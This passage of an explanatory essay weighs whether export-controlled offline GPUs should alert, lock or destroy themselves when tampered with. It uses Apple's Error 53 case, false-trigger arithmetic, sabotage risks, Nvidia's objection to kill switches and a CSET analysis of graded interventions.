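The same day, Apple released software that let owners restore their phones through a computer. Touch ID stayed off until an Apple technician repaired it, which was close to what Gruber had suggested. Apple also offered to reimburse customers who had paid for a replacement. The instructions are still online in Apple's *If you see Error 53 when you update or restore your iPhone*, so someone could probably still restore a phone that has gone unused since 2015.

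Apple could undo its mistake by changing the rule afterwards because the phones' circuits were still intact. An update can't restore a GPU whose circuits have burned out.

### The Australian case

In April 2017 Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), took Apple to court. The case ended in June 2018 with a penalty of 9 million Australian dollars. The court penalised Apple for what it told customers about their rights, not for the check itself.

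Apple admitted that between February 2015 and February 2016, its staff led at least 275 Australian customers to believe that they had no right to a free remedy if someone else had repaired their device. Its website gave the same impression for about two months. The court declared that an outside repair could not, by itself, remove a customer's legal rights. Apple offered a replacement, a refund or reimbursement to the roughly 5,000 Australians who had experienced Error 53. According to the ACCC's *iPhone and iPad misrepresentations cost Apple Inc $9 million in penalties*, Apple did so after learning of the regulator's investigation.

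The judge approved the agreed penalty but doubted that it would deter Apple, which might regard it as "loose change". He asked the regulator's lawyer how many minutes Apple would need to earn it, which is roughly 15 based on the annual sales in the judgment.

A warranty clause about opening the case might not protect the maker of a self-disabling GPU from similar claims. Consumer law might not cover a company that buys accelerators by the thousand, but such a buyer could demand a contract that guarantees compensation. If a faulty update destroyed 5,000 accelerators at an assumed price of $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $150 million.

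### How many shutdowns would be justified

Nobody has measured the false-trigger rate of an offline GPU, so the rates here are assumptions. Suppose a company owns 100,000 accelerators, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false trigger per year. The company loses ten a year. Suppose also that real violations occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year and that the sensors catch 99% of them. That adds about one justified shutdown a year. The justified share of all shutdowns is approximately:

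v × d / (v × d + f)

Here v is the rate of real violations, d the share that the sensors catch, and f the false-trigger rate. The result is about 9%, so ten of every eleven shutdowns punish an honest owner. Catching every violation would barely change this. Reducing false triggers tenfold would raise the share to 50%, and so would selling the GPUs to people who cheat ten times as often:

| Real violations per year among 100,000 accelerators | Justified share with ten false triggers a year | Justified share with one false trigger a year |
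|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% |

Even if the share is low, destruction may be justified, because the two kinds of error have different costs. At $30,000 each, ten accelerators cost $300,000, or 0.01% of the price of the fleet. Destruction would be better than doing nothing if each violation it stopped would have caused more than about $300,000 of harm, and a stolen AI model could be worth far more than that. But a temporary lock might stop the same violation without destroying the other ten accelerators. The owner also pays for the mistakes, while much of the benefit may go to other people.

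The maker would have trouble showing that the rate was as low as 1 in 10,000. Being 95% confident of it would take about 30,000 accelerator-years with no false triggers, such as 10,000 devices running for three years.

Faults with a shared cause are a greater danger than isolated ones. Error 53 reached many phones through the same software updates. If a faulty update had a 1% chance each year of destroying 5% of the fleet, the average loss from updates would be 50 accelerators a year, five times the loss from isolated faults. Most years would have no losses from updates, but when a faulty update did strike, 5,000 accelerators would fail at about the same time.

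Enclosing whole racks also changes the loss. If each of the 72 accelerators in a rack has its own sensor, and any sensor can disable the whole rack, the ten false triggers destroy about 720 accelerators a year. If each rack has only one sensor, with the same 1 in 10,000 false-trigger rate, the company's 1,389 racks have a false trigger about once every seven years. The average loss is again ten accelerators a year, but the company loses 72 at once. A rack sensor also has more to monitor than a sensor on one board, so its false-trigger rate may be higher.

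### False triggers that someone causes on purpose

An attacker can raise the false-trigger rate. Yonatan Cale's *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* argues that determining when a device should self-destruct is harder than building the mechanism.

An attacker could exploit this, as in Cale's example of sabotaging the air conditioning so that the GPUs overheat and destroy themselves. Once the owner gave up on the protection, the attacker would face ordinary GPUs without having defeated any sensors.

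Cale's argument about heat applies to any cautious trigger, and Cale also mentions shaking and a long power cut. Owners could cause some of these by accident, just as they can ruin an IBM card by letting its battery run flat. A designer can make the triggers less sensitive, but that gives an intruder more room to experiment. Cale concludes that stricter protection may not improve security unless the designer also has a way to deal with sabotage.

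IBM's two temperature limits partly address this problem. A GPU that paused at the lower limit would produce much less heat, so a cooling failure alone might never push it past the upper one. The owner would lose some working time during the pause, which would be of little use to an attacker.

This works less well for a network trigger. If a saboteur plugs in a cable, the connection is real, and waiting won't reveal who plugged it in. The device would need a response that the owner could reverse after finding the cable.

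### When nobody can open the case

Nobody can repair a GPU that is sealed for good. Cale points out that letting authorised people open it with a key creates another problem. A failed power supply could stop the lock from checking the key, and nobody could open the case to replace the power supply.

A permanent seal could waste many more accelerators than false triggers. If 2% of the 100,000 accelerators broke down each year, and technicians could have repaired half of those by opening the case (both figures are invented), sealing them would waste 1,000 accelerators a year, 100 times as many as the ten lost to false triggers.

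Apple's own technicians could repair Touch ID, which partly solved the problem. A GPU maker could likewise authorise certain technicians, but its customers would then depend on it for repairs, and an air-gapped military site might not let those technicians in. The maker could also put the parts that fail most often, such as fans and power supplies, outside the enclosure.

Cale is more optimistic about tamper protection in a guarded data centre. If cameras and spot inspections can reveal a break-in, the protection only has to slow the intruder down. The owner can then have a case that opens for repairs, and the designer doesn't have to find every bug in advance. But this depends on someone acting when an inspection finds a breach.

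### Nvidia's objection, and a reply

Nvidia published its case against kill switches in August 2025, while Congress was considering a bill on chip tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer.

Reber's main argument is that good security uses several layers so that one flaw can't disable a whole system, and a built-in kill switch creates such a flaw. NVIDIA says its GPUs are in MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems, where a malicious shutdown could be dangerous. Reber cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from 1993 that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and the government's access made people trust it less.

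He also objects to the loss of control, comparing a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake. He accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because they are optional and the user controls them.

A defender of the offline GPU could reply that its trigger is local and its maker can publish the rule, so the buyer would know about it before paying. The owner could see what the sensors detected and why the GPU had stopped. Nobody else could decide later that the owner shouldn't be using the GPU.

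This is a good answer to the parking-brake comparison, but Error 53 shows that a local rule isn't enough. Apple didn't send a command to each phone, but owners didn't know about the rule and the error message didn't explain it. A software update could change how the phone responded. If a GPU's maker can rewrite the rule in an update, it has something close to a remote switch, even if someone has to carry the update in by hand. The owner would need the right to refuse updates, or a rule that nobody can change.

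The reply is weaker against the security argument, because the owner's consent doesn't prevent sabotage. A published rule also helps saboteurs, who can learn from it how to disable a machine. Unless software can trigger the sensor, they have to physically reach each machine, so the danger is smaller than with a remote switch.

Supporters of chip controls might not accept the distinction either. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the Chip Security Act as saying it doesn't require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. That wording refers to a mechanism's effect, regardless of who controls it, so it seems to cover a local self-destruct too.

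### Alert, disconnect, lock or destroy

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes between narrow and broad interventions, which the debate about kill switches often treats as a single action. Someone might block one network address or many, or disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The analysis advises officials to look for the least disruptive intervention that will stop the incident. It compares AI kill switches to the safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a dangerous process without demolishing the plant.

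An offline GPU could respond to a connection in at least four ways:

| Response | What an honest owner loses after a mistake | Effect on a dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Time spent checking | None, unless someone else receives the alert |
| Disconnection | The connection, until someone fixes the fault | Stops the data, but the owner can try again |
| Temporary lock | Working time | Costs time, especially if only an outsider can release it |
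| Destruction | The accelerator | Costs the accelerator |

A $30,000 accelerator that lasts four years costs about $20 a day. Locking ten of them for a day by mistake would waste about $200, while destroying them would waste $300,000. Because a mistaken lock costs so much less, the designer can make the lock's trigger much more sensitive.

Recent proposals and products also favour reversible responses. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that a US bill with bipartisan support would let officials order the most powerful AI models to be throttled or fully shut down. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, its monitor for AI agents, as a watchdog on separate hardware. Sentry only quarantines agents that stray.

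Feldgoise and colleagues expect whoever orders a shutdown to ask where the incident started, which intervention would stop it and who controls that intervention. An offline GPU can't investigate, so its designer has to choose the response in advance. A cautious design would cut an unexpected connection immediately and display the reason in plain language. If the connection came back, the GPU would lock until someone inspected it.

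A design could still destroy the GPU when someone opens the enclosure, but only if honest owners have no ordinary reason to open it. Apple's check did not meet that condition, because people often need to replace broken screens.
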